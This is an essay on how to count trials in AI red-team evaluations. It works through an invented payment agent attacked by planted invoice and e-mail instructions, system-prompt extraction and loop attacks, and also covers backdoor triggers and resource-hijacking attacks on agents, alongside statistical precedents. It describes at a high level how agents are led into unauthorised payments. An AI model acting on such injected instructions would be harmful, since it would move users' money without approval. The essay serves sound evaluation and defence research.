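# Which Trials Count Toward a Failure Rate in Adversarial Evaluations

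## What a failure rate counts, and why some attacks cannot add to it

In an adversarial evaluation, also called red teaming, people attack an AI system by hand or with software and record how often it does something it should not do. Testers traditionally used it to learn which kinds of attack work at all. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift towards numerical results, often an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that a judge scores as successful.

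Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AI companies cite evaluation results in safety reports and press releases as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy, and that regulators have begun to rely on these results too. The most reassuring result is many attacks with no failures. The way trials are counted matters most for this result, because the number of trials is the only figure left for estimating the failure rate.

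### The parts of the fraction

A trial is one run of the system under test that ends in a recorded outcome. A failure is the outcome the testers are looking for, such as a leaked password or an unapproved payment. The same event is a success for the attacker, so a failure rate and an attack success rate can be the same number. To get a rate, testers divide the number of failures, the numerator, by the number of trials in some set, the denominator. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method or a goal. If the set includes trials from several families, the result is a pooled rate.

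The numerator can be hard to count because somebody has to decide whether a failure occurred. Chouldechova and colleagues mention human readers, simple text matching and other language models as possible judges, and they regard the judge as an often very imperfect stand-in for the testers' actual criteria. Payments are fairly easy to judge, because the money either moved without approval or it did not. An invented example shows why the denominator is harder to count than it looks.

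Suppose a company has built a payment agent, a language model that reads invoices and messages and can send money through a software tool. The company runs 600 trials to measure how often the agent makes an unauthorised payment. In 60 of them an attacker plants a false payment instruction in an invoice, and in another 60 the instruction arrives by e-mail. In another 120, testers try to make the agent reveal its system prompt (its developer's standing instructions), using a harness (the software that surrounds the model and supplies its tools) that has no payment tool. In a further 120, they try to trap the agent in an endless loop while it works on a read-only account, where it can see balances but cannot move money.

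The remaining 240 trials are ordinary office tasks with the payment tool active but no attack. They serve as negative controls, showing what the agent does when nobody is attacking it. The agent makes no unauthorised payment in any of the 600 trials.

| Group | Trials | Attack? | Could an unauthorised payment happen? | Unauthorised payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice attacks | 60 | yes | yes | 0 |
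| E-mail attacks | 60 | yes | yes | 0 |
| System-prompt extraction, no payment tool | 120 | yes | no | 0 |
| Looping, read-only account | 120 | yes | no | 0 |
| Ordinary tasks, payment tool active | 240 | no | yes, by accident | 0 |

Such a suite is reasonable, since leaked system prompts and runaway loops are also failures that a careful company would want to test for. Each type of failure should be counted separately. A problem arises only when someone divides the number of unauthorised payments by the number of trials in the whole suite.

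### Being an attack and being able to fail

Whether a trial is an attack does not determine whether it could have ended in the failure. In each of the 240 control trials, nobody attacks the agent, but its payment tool works, so it might misread an invoice and pay a supplier no one had approved. The extraction and loop trials are attacks, but no reply from the model could have moved any money. So 240 of the 360 attack trials could not have produced the failure.

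The sentence "we attacked the agent 360 times and it never made an unauthorised payment" is therefore true but misleading. A listener will assume that the agent had 360 chances to make such a payment under attack, when it had only 120.

An eligible trial is one in which the failure could have occurred and would have been recorded. The example has 360 eligible trials, made up of the 120 invoice and e-mail attacks and the 240 controls. Only the 120 attacks bear on how often the agent fails *under attack*. The example also happens to have 360 attack trials, so the two sets are easy to confuse, but they share only those 120 trials.

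People probably began merging the two questions for an innocent reason. In the jailbreaking studies that Chouldechova and colleagues take as their main case, testers disguise a harmful request and ask whether the reply meets the criteria for success *with respect to that request*. Every attack therefore aims at the failure the judge scores, so counting attacks is the same as counting attempts at that failure. When an agent has several tools and the attack families in a suite pursue different goals, an attack may not aim at the failure being scored, but evaluators can easily keep dividing by the total number of attacks out of habit.

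### Structural and sampling zeros

Statisticians met a version of this problem decades ago in contingency tables, which sort a sample by two or more characteristics and count the cases in each cell. Some cells are empty, and the right treatment depends on why. *Discrete Multivariate Analysis* (Bishop, Fienberg and Holland, 1975) has a chapter on tables with missing cells, and later work still cites the book for the idea of a structural zero, a cell that stays empty however large the sample is. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021), which cites it, gives the example of a three-year-old child who attends a secondary school.

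A sampling zero is an empty cell that could have had something in it. *Incomplete Tables, Separability and Collapsibility* (Andersen, 1994) calls this a random zero and distinguishes it from a structural zero by its expected count. A sampling zero has an observed count of zero but a positive expected count, while a structural zero has an expected count of zero, which the analyst knows beforehand. *Zero Cells* (Junker, 2007), a set of lecture notes, adds that a sampling zero would eventually fill up if the sample kept growing.

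A possible outcome can take a long time to appear. Junker points out that a true-or-false test with ten questions has 1,024 possible patterns of answers, many of them with a probability of one in a thousand or less, so even a large class will leave most patterns unused. The same thing happened in the National Halothane Study, an American study of deaths after surgery that prompted much of the early work on this subject. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2006), in *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis*, recall that the samples were relatively large, but that a large number of the death counts were zero once the researchers had divided the samples among the many categories of interest. A zero count did not mean that patients in that category could not die.

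In the payment example, the zeros for the invoice attacks, the e-mail attacks and the controls are sampling zeros, while the zeros for the extraction and loop families are structural.

Structural zeros have different causes, and the differences matter for testing. Some come from the nature of the things under study. O'Reilly's *The Problem of Zeros* attributes others to the design of the study, and the extraction family belongs with these. A request for the system prompt does not make a payment logically impossible. If the same 120 prompts were run in a harness with a working payment tool, a sufficiently confused agent might send money. The zero therefore depends on the attack, the harness and the account together, and one should not infer it from the wording of the attack alone.

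Whether a trial is eligible also depends on how the testers define the failure. If they counted every *attempt* at an unauthorised payment, including those the bank refuses, and the agent on the read-only account still had a payment tool to call, the loop trials would become eligible. Kaur makes the related point that the scoring rule defines the event testers count, so a stricter rule can raise the rate even when the model is the same.

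Junker says the method of observation can also cause blank cells. In his example, biologists catch some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. His table shows 11 animals caught both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second. The animals that escaped both times exist but leave no record, so their cell is blank. If the two catches are independent, the estimate for that cell is 43 × 34 / 11, or about 133 animals, which is more than the 88 that were caught. Junker contrasts this with a survey in which people choose between pairs of colas. The cell for people who prefer Cola A to Cola A is also blank, but it makes no sense to estimate a value for it.

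The extraction family resembles the cola table, since without a payment tool there are no payments to miss. A harness with a working payment tool but a broken transaction log would resemble the animals, because its count would be zero however many payments the agent made. This is why the definition of an eligible trial needs its second half, "and would have been recorded".

Once analysts know that a zero is structural, they customarily remove the cell. Junker recommends printing a dash there instead of a 0, because the cell is really a kind of missing data, and leaving it out of the statistical model; sampling zeros have to stay in. This carries over to failure rates only in part. If the rows of the table are the five groups of trials and the columns are "unauthorised payment" and "none", the dash goes only in the cell where "extraction" meets "unauthorised payment". The 120 trials in the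 neighbouring cell really took place. But the dash means that the row has only one possible outcome, so a thousand more runs would give no information about how often the agent pays when it is able to. Statisticians devised the convention for fitting models to tables, and it does not settle whether those 120 trials belong in the denominator of a published rate.

The counts alone also do not show which zeros are structural. The invoice and e-mail attacks together yielded 0 failures in 120 trials, as did the extraction family, and only knowledge of the harness distinguishes the two results. Software does not remove the need for that knowledge. Fienberg and Rinaldo quote the manual for SAS, a widely used statistics package, on a procedure that treats every zero in the usual kind of table as structural unless the user specifies otherwise. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with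 possibly zero-probability cells* includes a third class, zeros whose nature is undecided because they fit a probability of zero and a small positive one equally well. An attack family that looks harmless but that no one has checked would belong in this class.

### How much a clean record rules out

A test can produce no failures even when the agent's failure rate is above zero. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of attacks has about a 30% chance of making none in 120 attacks. So testers who see no failures usually want an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with their results.

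The margin of error used in opinion polls doesn't work when the observed failure rate is zero. Its width depends on that rate, so it shrinks to zero too, as if the true rate were known with certainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, warns that the commonly used approximations cannot handle a count of zero. The exact calculation is short.

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in the failure, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect another. A single trial then passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which that likelihood has fallen to 5%:

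(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is a one-sided 95% bound. Any failure rate above it would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. (It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, which is a different kind of statement and needs assumptions about how likely various rates were before the test.)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this approximation, now known as the rule of three, to medical readers in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate in more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound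 is 9.5%. The rule is always slightly too high, but the gap shrinks quickly as n grows.

The 3/n approximation works only when the failure count is zero. One unauthorised payment among the 120 invoice and e-mail attacks would raise the exact bound from 2.47% to about 3.9%.

Readers who check such figures with a statistics program may get a different answer, usually for a harmless reason. Many programs print a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero failures, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot fall below it, so the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 0 failures in 120 trials, the exact upper limit of that interval is 3.03%.

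The figures below assume that trials are independent, which is a strong assumption. Kaur, who applies the zero-failure bound to red teaming, states her results for "approximately independent" trials. If the 60 invoice attacks were really one invoice with 60 different dates, an agent that recognized the first as an attack would probably recognize the rest, and the effective number of trials would be much closer to one than to sixty.

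### One set of results, three bounds

The formula is meant for zero-numerator problems, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines as those in which the event is "conceivably possible" but has not yet occurred in the available data. The extraction and loop trials do not fit this definition, because an unauthorised payment was not possible in them. The formula's only input is n, however, so it still produces a result if a tester counts those trials and enters 600.

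| Trials in the denominator | n | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Every attack trial | 360 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Every eligible attack trial | 120 | 2.47% | 2.50% |

Every row describes the same agent, the same 600 recorded outcomes and an observed failure rate of 0%, yet the highest bound is almost five times the lowest. That difference is large enough to change what a company can claim. Kaur calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% at this level of confidence takes 299 clean trials. The payment agent has more than enough trials if they are counted as 600 or 360, but far too few if they are counted as 120.

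The arithmetic behind all three figures is correct, but they are bounds on different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity, over a stated population of trials, that a rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the danger of mixing estimands with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison, nor would it reconcile 0.50% with 2.47%.

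There are three views of which trials belong in the denominator. The first is that evaluators should count every trial they ran (or every attack, if the figure is an attack success rate), including those that could not have ended in the failure. The second is that they should count only the trials that could have failed, which leaves 120 when the question is how the payment agent behaves under attack. The third is that they should report each attack family separately, with its own count and, where it makes sense, its own bound.

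## The case for counting every trial that was run

Careful evaluators sometimes deliberately count every attack. For the payment agent, this means dividing its failures by all 360 attacks, even though 240 of them could not have moved any money. The case for doing this is strongest when a test compares several defences.

### The same denominator for every defence

Suppose a less careful agent makes 12 unauthorised payments in the 60 e-mail attacks. The company installs a filter that discards suspicious e-mails before the agent reads them, and repeats the 60 attacks. The filter stops 45 of them, and the 15 that get through cause 3 payments. The failure rate falls from 20% to 5% if all 60 attacks are counted, but stays at 20% (3 in 15) if only the attacks that reached the agent are counted. The 20% figure makes the filter appear to do nothing, although the payments have fallen from 12 to 3.

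The filter can even appear harmful. If it stops 54 crude e-mails and lets through the six cleverest, and three of those succeed, the success rate among attacks that reached the agent rises from 20% to 50%, even though the company now makes 3 fraudulent payments instead of 12. The company presumably doesn't care whether the model prevented the other payments by recognising the fraud or the filter did so by keeping the e-mails from the model.

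This is why *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed set of attacks as the denominator for its main results. MetaPI is a toolkit for testing agents against instructions that attackers hide in the material the agents read.

A shared denominator also makes it easy to see where two sets of results disagree. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of the same kind of attack, scored in two ways, with every run in the denominator both times. The two methods nearly agree on complete successes, at 5.6% and 5.3% of runs, but differ on partial compliance, at 2.0% and 7.3%. All other runs fall into one category, "failure / not reached", which mixes attacks the agent resisted with attacks that never reached it. The mixing probably does little harm here, because under the first scoring method 68.4% of runs ended in an explicit refusal, and in another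 21.6% the hostile content reached the model without achieving its goal. If a refusal means that the model saw the attack, then the attack may not have reached the model in only about 2% of runs.

Finally, counting every trial keeps the evaluator from choosing which ones to exclude, including for reasons thought of only after a failure. It also protects against honest mistakes about which prompts can cause a failure. If an extraction prompt unexpectedly caused a payment, an evaluator who had already excluded that family of prompts as harmless might never look for it.

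### Intention-to-treat

Medicine has a well-established version of this rule, called intention-to-treat analysis. In a randomised clinical trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to the drug or the comparison treatment. Some patients then stop taking their pills or never start, but researchers still analyse them as part of their assigned group.

A hypothetical drug trial shows why. Two groups of 100 patients each contain 20 frail people, half of whom die, and 80 healthier people, a tenth of whom die. The drug has no effect on survival, so 18 people die in each group. But all 20 frail patients in the drug group stop taking it because it causes nausea. If the researchers count only the patients who stayed on their treatment, they find 8 deaths in 80 (10%) with the drug and 18 in 100 (18%) without it, so the drug seems to reduce deaths. Counting everybody gives the correct rate of 18%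 in both groups. The e-mail filter caused the same kind of distortion in the opposite direction, because it removed the weak attacks and left the strong ones.

Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set out the principle in a joint guideline called E9, which the American drug regulator, the FDA, published in *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998). E9 gives two main reasons for staying close to the full set of randomised patients. Preserving the random assignment helps to prevent bias and gives statistical tests a secure foundation, and the resulting estimates will often be closer to what doctors later see in practice.

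Permutt (2025), an FDA statistician presenting his own views, is firm about the first reason, that comparisons of all randomised patients are valid but comparisons of subsets not formed at random may be confounded. He is less sure about the second, that doctors should consider everyone who gets a prescription because patients fail to follow their treatment in real life as well as in trials. He asks which real life a trial represents.

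Both reasons are weaker for an attack suite. Random assignment tends to give the two groups a similar mix of patients, even in unmeasured respects, but the testers didn't assign the payment agent's attacks at random. They ran all 120 extraction prompts in a harness without a payment tool, and their reasons for writing 120 prompts, rather than 12 or 1,200, had nothing to do with payments.

Testers comparing two defences do not need random assignment, because they can reset the agent and run every attack against both. Doctors can sometimes give one patient two treatments in turn, but the first may still be having an effect when the second begins. Intention-to-treat protects a comparison between groups, so that protection does not extend to a single failure rate such as the payment agent's 0 in 360, which comes from only one group.

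### What the medical rule allows researchers to leave out

E9 does not in fact require researchers to count everyone. According to the FDA text, they can drop patients who failed an entry criterion without introducing bias if they meet four conditions:

- they measured the criterion before randomisation;
- they can detect violations completely objectively;
- they checked all patients equally closely;
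- they drop every violation they find.

The extraction and loop trials would pass an equivalent test for exclusion. Testers can check before the run, in the same way for every trial, whether the harness has a payment tool and whether the account allows payments. The 45 e-mails that the filter stopped would not pass, because the filter acted during the run and was itself under test. So the medical precedent supports counting attacks that a defence blocked, but not attacks that could never have caused a payment from any agent in that harness.

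Unauthorised payments are more like side effects than cures, and for side effects E9 starts from a smaller set of patients. The safety analysis usually covers those who took at least one dose, and the incidence of a side effect is usually the number of patients who had it divided by the number at risk. The FDA text adds that the right denominator is not always obvious, and that researchers should define it in the trial protocol.

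Whether counting every patient is conservative also depends on the claim being tested. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is *better*, patients who stopped taking it usually shrink the apparent benefit. Counting them makes the claim harder to establish, which is why statisticians call the method conservative. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is *no worse* than an old one, the same shrinkage makes the claim easier to establish, and E9 cautions that using the full set of patients is generally not conservative there.

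Many safety claims about AI systems are of this second type. Suppose an old agent makes 6 unauthorised payments in the 120 attacks that could cause one, and its replacement makes 12. The rates are 5% and 10%, a gap of five percentage points. Over all 360 attacks, the rates are 1.7% and 3.3%, a gap of 1.7 points. Ignoring chance variation, a company that had agreed to accept a replacement up to two points worse would reject this one if it counted only the 120 attacks, but approve it if it counted all 360.

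Regulators later revised their account of intention-to-treat in an addendum, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which divides the principle into three parts. Researchers should include all patients "relevant for the research question", keep them in their randomised groups, and follow them up and use their results whether or not they kept to the treatment. The first part leaves room to argue about relevance. A trial on a read-only account, for example, hardly seems relevant to how often an agent sends money.

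The addendum's main contribution is to make researchers decide what to estimate before they decide whom to count. It defines an intercurrent event as something that happens after treatment begins and either changes what a measurement means or prevents the measurement from being made. Stopping a drug is one example, and the filter's interception of an e-mail is a reasonable counterpart. In what the addendum calls a treatment policy strategy, researchers use each patient's result whether or not such an event occurred. For the filter, this gives 3 payments in 60 attacks, which measures the combined protection of the filter and the model.

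Someone may instead want to know how the model responds to attacks that get past the filter. The FDA addendum warns against simply comparing patients who had an event under one treatment with those who had it under another, since they are often different kinds of patients. It also suggests reporting more about the event, such as the proportion of patients in each group who took extra medication. An evaluator could likewise report 3 payments in 60 attacks and add that the filter stopped 45.

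### How harmless trials dilute a rate

The main objection to counting every trial has a precise form in research on computer memory. Radiation occasionally flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and programmers write protective code to detect or repair the damage. Real flips are very rare, so testers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They usually flip one bit per run on a simulated machine and record whether the program still behaves correctly. The standard summary is fault coverage, the share of injected faults that do no harm, which equals one minus the failure rate.

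*Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) argues that researchers should stop using coverage to compare programs. Its example is a small program that prints "Hi". The program runs for 8 processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 8 × 16 = 128 possible faults, each a flip of one bit in one cycle. Each letter occupies 8 bits and is vulnerable for the 3 cycles between the program storing it and reading it back. So 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 of the possible faults spoil the output, and coverage, the share that do not, is 1 − 48/128 = 62.5%.

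They then add four instructions at the start of the program that do nothing. The program now runs for 12 cycles, which gives 12 × 16 = 192 possible faults, and the same 48 spoil the output. Coverage rises to 1 − 48/192 = 75%, and adding more idle instructions could bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. The extraction and loop trials affect the payment agent's failure rate in the same way.

The same thing happened with real protective code. Schirmeier and colleagues returned to two test programs they had earlier protected with checksums and duplicates of important data.

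| Program | Version | Fault coverage | Weighted failures | Running time (cycles) | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2 | unprotected | 87.97% | 5.08 × 10^11 | 559,868,647 | 942 |
| BIN_SEM2 | protected | 99.99% | 3.15 × 10^8 | 559,905,321 | 1,134 |
| SYNC2 | unprotected | 87.07% | 8.55 × 10^7 | 313,132 | 264 |
| SYNC2 | protected | 98.76% | 5.02 × 10^8 | 10,170,140 | 496 |

Testers weight the failures because a bit flip in a piece of data has the same effect at any moment between the last use of that data and the next time the program reads it. They therefore run one experiment for the whole interval and count its result once for every moment in it.

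Coverage rose by about 12 percentage points in both programs, but failures fell by a factor of about 1,600 in BIN_SEM2 and rose almost sixfold in SYNC2. The protected version of SYNC2 ran about 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, which gave radiation about 61 times as many opportunities to flip a bit. The share of faults that did harm fell only about tenfold, from 12.93% to 1.24%, which was too little to offset the extra opportunities. Anyone who relied on coverage would have chosen the version of SYNC2 that fails more often.

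### Why counting only "activated" faults does not solve it

Other researchers had proposed a remedy, which is to count only faults that become active, meaning that the program reads the damaged data. The harmless faults that the four idle instructions added would then drop out of the denominator, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

Schirmeier and colleagues answer with a second trick. They replace the idle instructions with four that read the two stored bytes and discard the values. The added faults now count as active but still do no harm, and they calculate that coverage returns to 75%. They also object that activation is vague. One tester might leave out only memory that the program never uses, another might also leave out data that the program will soon overwrite, and a third might leave out errors that later arithmetic will cancel, so each would get a different denominator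 from the same program.

This supports the case for counting every trial, because it is similarly unclear what counts as a real attempt against an agent. An attack might count if the agent has a payment tool, if the hostile text reached the model, or only if the model noticed it. The second trick has a counterpart too. If the testers gave the extraction harness a working payment tool but left the prompts unchanged, all 120 trials would become eligible, even though asking a model to reveal its system prompt is very unlikely to obtain money. The failure rate would be almost as diluted as before.

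Still, the difficulty is smaller for the original payment suite, because testers can check the setup directly to see whether a payment tool is missing. They have to infer activation, which depends on what the program does with the data during a run.

### Comparing failures instead of rates

Schirmeier and colleagues' own solution is to drop the denominator and compare the absolute number of failures. The reasoning takes only a few steps. Let F be the number of possible faults that cause a failure, w the number of possible faults altogether, and g the tiny probability that a given bit flips in a given cycle. Two flips in one short run are so unlikely that they can be ignored, which leaves

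P(failure) ≈ P(failure given one flip) × P(one flip) ≈ (F/w) × (g × w) = F × g.

The w cancels because a longer program has a smaller share of harmful faults but is hit by proportionately more faults. Since g is the same for both programs, the one with the smaller F fails less often. The "Hi" program has 48 harmful faults with or without the idle instructions, so its chance of failing stays the same.

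When testers try only a sample of the possible faults, they have to scale the failure count up to the full set. If they tried 64 faults in each version of the "Hi" program, they would expect 24 failures in the original and 16 in the padded one. The original has 128 possible faults and the padded version has 192, so the scaled counts are 128 × 24/64 = 48 and 192 × 16/64 = 48.

This method also works for an attack suite if the testers run the same attacks against both systems. In the earlier comparison, the old agent made 6 unauthorised payments and its replacement made 12. Adding attacks that cannot succeed against either agent would not change those counts.

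If the attacks differ, raw counts are not enough. Three failures in one company's 200 attacks and five in another's 2,000 cannot be ranked until someone knows how many attacks of each kind the two products will face. In the memory tests, testers can work out the equivalent figure from the program's running time and memory use, and radiation strikes at random. Human attackers choose their targets and repeat what works, so an evaluator will rarely have a comparable figure. Schirmeier and colleagues note that testers looking for bugs can inject any faults, but those estimating a failure rate need faults that follow a realistic pattern. Attack suites often began as searches for weaknesses, and evaluators now use them to estimate failure rates.

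Failure counts are also no help in comparing two agents that never failed, even if one faced 12 attacks and the other 1,200.

### The defender's reply

Someone who favours counting every attack can accept the memory results and still keep the rule. Coverage misled people because the protective code changed the number of possible faults, so the two percentages had different denominators. Schirmeier and colleagues identify this as the central problem. A defender of the rule can then argue that dilution should mislead nobody if evaluators run the same published list of attacks against every system.

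This is right for ranking defences within one study. Twelve payments give twice the failure rate of six whether the evaluator divides both by 120 or by 360. But the evaluator has to count whole attacks. If the denominator were the number of actions the agent took, a defence that made the agent take more harmless actions would lower the rate, just as the idle instructions did.

A fixed list of trials makes failure rates comparable only when everyone uses the same version of it, and this condition is harder to meet from one year to the next. Suppose a company adds 240 extraction prompts to its suite and its agent again makes 12 unauthorised payments. The rate falls from 12 in 360 (3.3%) to 12 in 600 (2%), even though the agent has not improved.

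A published description of the suite also has to include more than the families and their sizes. A reader cannot tell from "System-prompt extraction, 120 trials" that the harness had no payment tool. Someone who knows this can recalculate the rate over 120 attacks, but the published rate over 360 does not help them judge how often the agent pays.

Full disclosure also does not help the company that allowed its replacement agent to be up to two points worse. Both agents faced the same 360 attacks, and those attacks could have been fully disclosed, but the gap still shrank from 5 points to 1.7. The reply holds for the order of two systems and the ratio between their rates, but not for the difference between the rates or for any claim that a rate is below a fixed limit.

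The 0.83% figure would be a reasonable bound for the original payment agent in one situation, where two-thirds of the attacks it met in use were extraction and loop attacks on components that cannot move money. The suite would then match the agent's real exposure, and the figure would describe the average attack. But the testers did not choose their trial counts on that basis, and an attacker who wants money can choose to send only false invoices.

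## The case for counting only trials that could have failed

An attacker who sends only false invoices never encounters the extraction harness or the read-only account, so the 240 trials in those two families cannot be used to estimate that attacker's chance of success. The case for leaving them out applies to any attacker, because they give no information about how well the agent resists making a payment.

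An agent that obeys every payment instruction it reads would make an unauthorised payment in each of the payment suite's 120 invoice and e-mail attacks, and none in the other 240 attacks, where it has no means of paying. If testers count every attack, its failure rate is 33%, and the company could announce that the agent withstood two attacks in three, even though it resisted none. If they count only the eligible attacks, they get the correct rate of 100%.

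The formula for a clean record leads to the same place. Let p be the chance that an eligible attack causes a payment. The 120 eligible attacks all pass without one with probability (1 − p)^120. Each of the other 240 passes with probability 1, whatever p is, so the probability of the whole record is

(1 − p)^120 × 1^240 = (1 − p)^120.

The extra trials drop out, so the upper bound on p stays at 2.47% however many more of them the company runs.

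When some attacks succeed, the rate over all attacks equals the rate over eligible attacks multiplied by the eligible share of the suite. With 12 payments, that is 10% × 1/3, or 3.3%. Only the 10% describes the agent, since the 1/3 describes the suite.

### The population at risk

Epidemiologists have to undo the same multiplication. To find how often a disease arises, they divide the number of new cases by the population at risk, meaning the people who could have developed it. Endometrial cancer starts in the lining of the uterus, so a woman who has had a hysterectomy (surgical removal of the uterus) can no longer get it. The operation is common enough to affect the rate. In *Effect of hysterectomy on incidence trends of endometrial and cervical cancer*, Luoto, Raitanen and colleagues (2004) report that about a fifth of women aged 45 to 64 in Finland have had one, as have about a third of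 women aged 45 and older in the United States.

They used hospital records to estimate how many Finnish women in each age group had had the operation, then recalculated the cancer rates. In 1999 the rate of endometrial cancer was 146 per million when they counted all women and 188 per million, or 29% higher, when they counted only women with a uterus. A correction notice later that year replaced a table and one hysterectomy figure but did not change the sentence that gives these two rates. Dividing 146 by 188 gives 0.78, about what one would expect if roughly a fifth of women were not at risk.

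The uncorrected rate also showed a misleading trend. It levelled off in the 1980s, but Luoto and colleagues conclude that this was an artefact of the growing number of hysterectomies. They cite earlier work from Canada in which mortality from endometrial cancer appeared to fall but was flat after correction. The payment agent's apparent improvement after the company added 240 extraction prompts was the same kind of artefact.

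Comparisons between groups can also be misleading, because some groups have more hysterectomies than others. Xie, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in hysterectomy-corrected endometrial cancer incidence trends by histologic subtype*, studied California from 2012 to 2019. Black women appeared to have the lowest rate of the most common type of endometrial cancer before the rates were corrected for hysterectomy, but after correction their rate was similar to those of Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander women. The age group with the highest rate also changed, from 55–64 to 65 and over.

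Epidemiologists accept this principle more often than they apply it. Researchers argued over 40 years ago for counting only people who still had a uterus, according to *Sex and Gender Multidimensionality in Epidemiologic Research*, but the available data often did not show who did. Luoto and colleagues found in 2004 that no country made this correction systematically, and Xie and colleagues write that most estimates still omit it. Testers build their own harnesses, so they have less excuse for omitting the equivalent correction.

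The uncorrected rate is still useful for planning. A hospital estimating how many cancer patients to expect needs the number of cases per million women, including those who have had a hysterectomy. But that rate understates the risk to a woman who still has a uterus.

Surgeons often treat endometrial cancer by removing the uterus, so a survey taken afterwards will find many patients without one. Subtracting everyone without a uterus would remove those patients from the denominator even though their cancers are in the numerator. Xie and colleagues therefore added them back in their Californian analysis. A tester could make the same mistake if the bank froze the payment agent's account after every unauthorised payment. If the tester judged eligibility by whether the account could still send money at the end of each run, they would exclude exactly the runs that failed.

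### Images that were already wrong

Researchers who attack image classifiers have long had to decide what to do with images the classifier gets wrong anyway. They alter an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and if it mislabels the untouched image, the attack has nothing left to achieve. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) accordingly describes adversarial examples as slightly altered versions of *correctly classified* images. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that recognise targets in radar images, has the rule as a formula:

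fooling rate = (images labelled correctly without the attack and wrongly with it) / (images labelled correctly without the attack).

It treats "attack success rate" as another name for this measure and traces the measure to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who called it the error rate.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack makes it mislabel 270 of those 900, and it still mislabels 95 of the other 100. The fooling rate is 270/900, or 30%. Counting all 1,000 images would give 365/1,000, or 36.5%, and would credit the attacker with 95 images that the classifier had mislabelled before the attack. These extra trials raise the rate, whereas the extraction prompts lower the payment agent's rate. Researchers leave out both because the attack made little or no difference to the result.

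Backdoor attacks raise a similar problem. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model assigns any image containing a hidden signal, called a trigger, to a chosen target class. Testers add the trigger to test images and count how many the model assigns to that class. Some of those images already belong to the target class, so a correct answer would count as a successful attack. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), which uses handwritten digits, averages the attack's success rate over all test digits except the target digit.

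Other definitions are looser. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) defines success over "any poisoned test images", meaning any that carry the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) counts test images that the model *incorrectly* assigns to the target class. This keeps genuine members of that class out of the numerator but leaves unclear whether they stay in the denominator.

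The choice is easy to test on an invented set of 1,000 digits, 100 of each. The target is 3, and the classifier makes no mistakes when it isn't under attack.

| Effect of the trigger on the 900 other digits | Real 3s in numerator and denominator | Real 3s in denominator only | Real 3s left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None become 3s | 100/1,000 = 10% | 0/1,000 = 0% | 0/900 = 0% |
| Half become 3s | 550/1,000 = 55% | 450/1,000 = 45% | 450/900 = 50% |
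| All become 3s | 1,000/1,000 = 100% | 900/1,000 = 90% | 900/900 = 100% |

Only the last column gives 0% to a backdoor that does nothing and 100% to one that always works.

The two conventions differ in whether the denominator depends on the model being tested. Whether a digit is a 3 doesn't depend on the model, but which images are labeled correctly does, so under that convention two classifiers with different weaknesses get different denominators from the same 1,000 images.

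### Attacks that worked without the defence

People who test defences often run each attack on the undefended system first, keep the attacks that work, and count how many of those the defence stops. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), for example, rates a defence by how often it restores the right label to attacked images that the undefended classifier got wrong.

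*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set and then goes back to the wider one. It studies resource hijacking, in which an outsider persuades an agent to spend something valuable, such as computing time or paid access to another model, for the outsider's benefit. The test suite has 900 attack prompts. With the agent framework OpenClaw and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 84.1% of the runs that could be scored ended in a hijacking.

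Zeng and colleagues then tested a defence called ResGate, which reads each request before the agent starts. A small language model identifies the resource and what the request would do with it, and ordinary code checks the answer against a list of permitted uses. They calculate the interception rate over the 750 attacks that had succeeded without the defence. To calculate the attack success rate with ResGate in place, they divide the number of attacks it did not intercept by the number of *all* scorable cases, which gives 23.6%.

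They don't print an overall interception rate, but it follows from their other figures. If 750 successes were 84.1% of the scorable runs, there were about 890 such runs, and 23.6% of those is about 210. So about 540 of the 750 attacks were stopped, or 72%. The two rates fit together:

84.1% × (100% − 72%) ≈ 23.6%.

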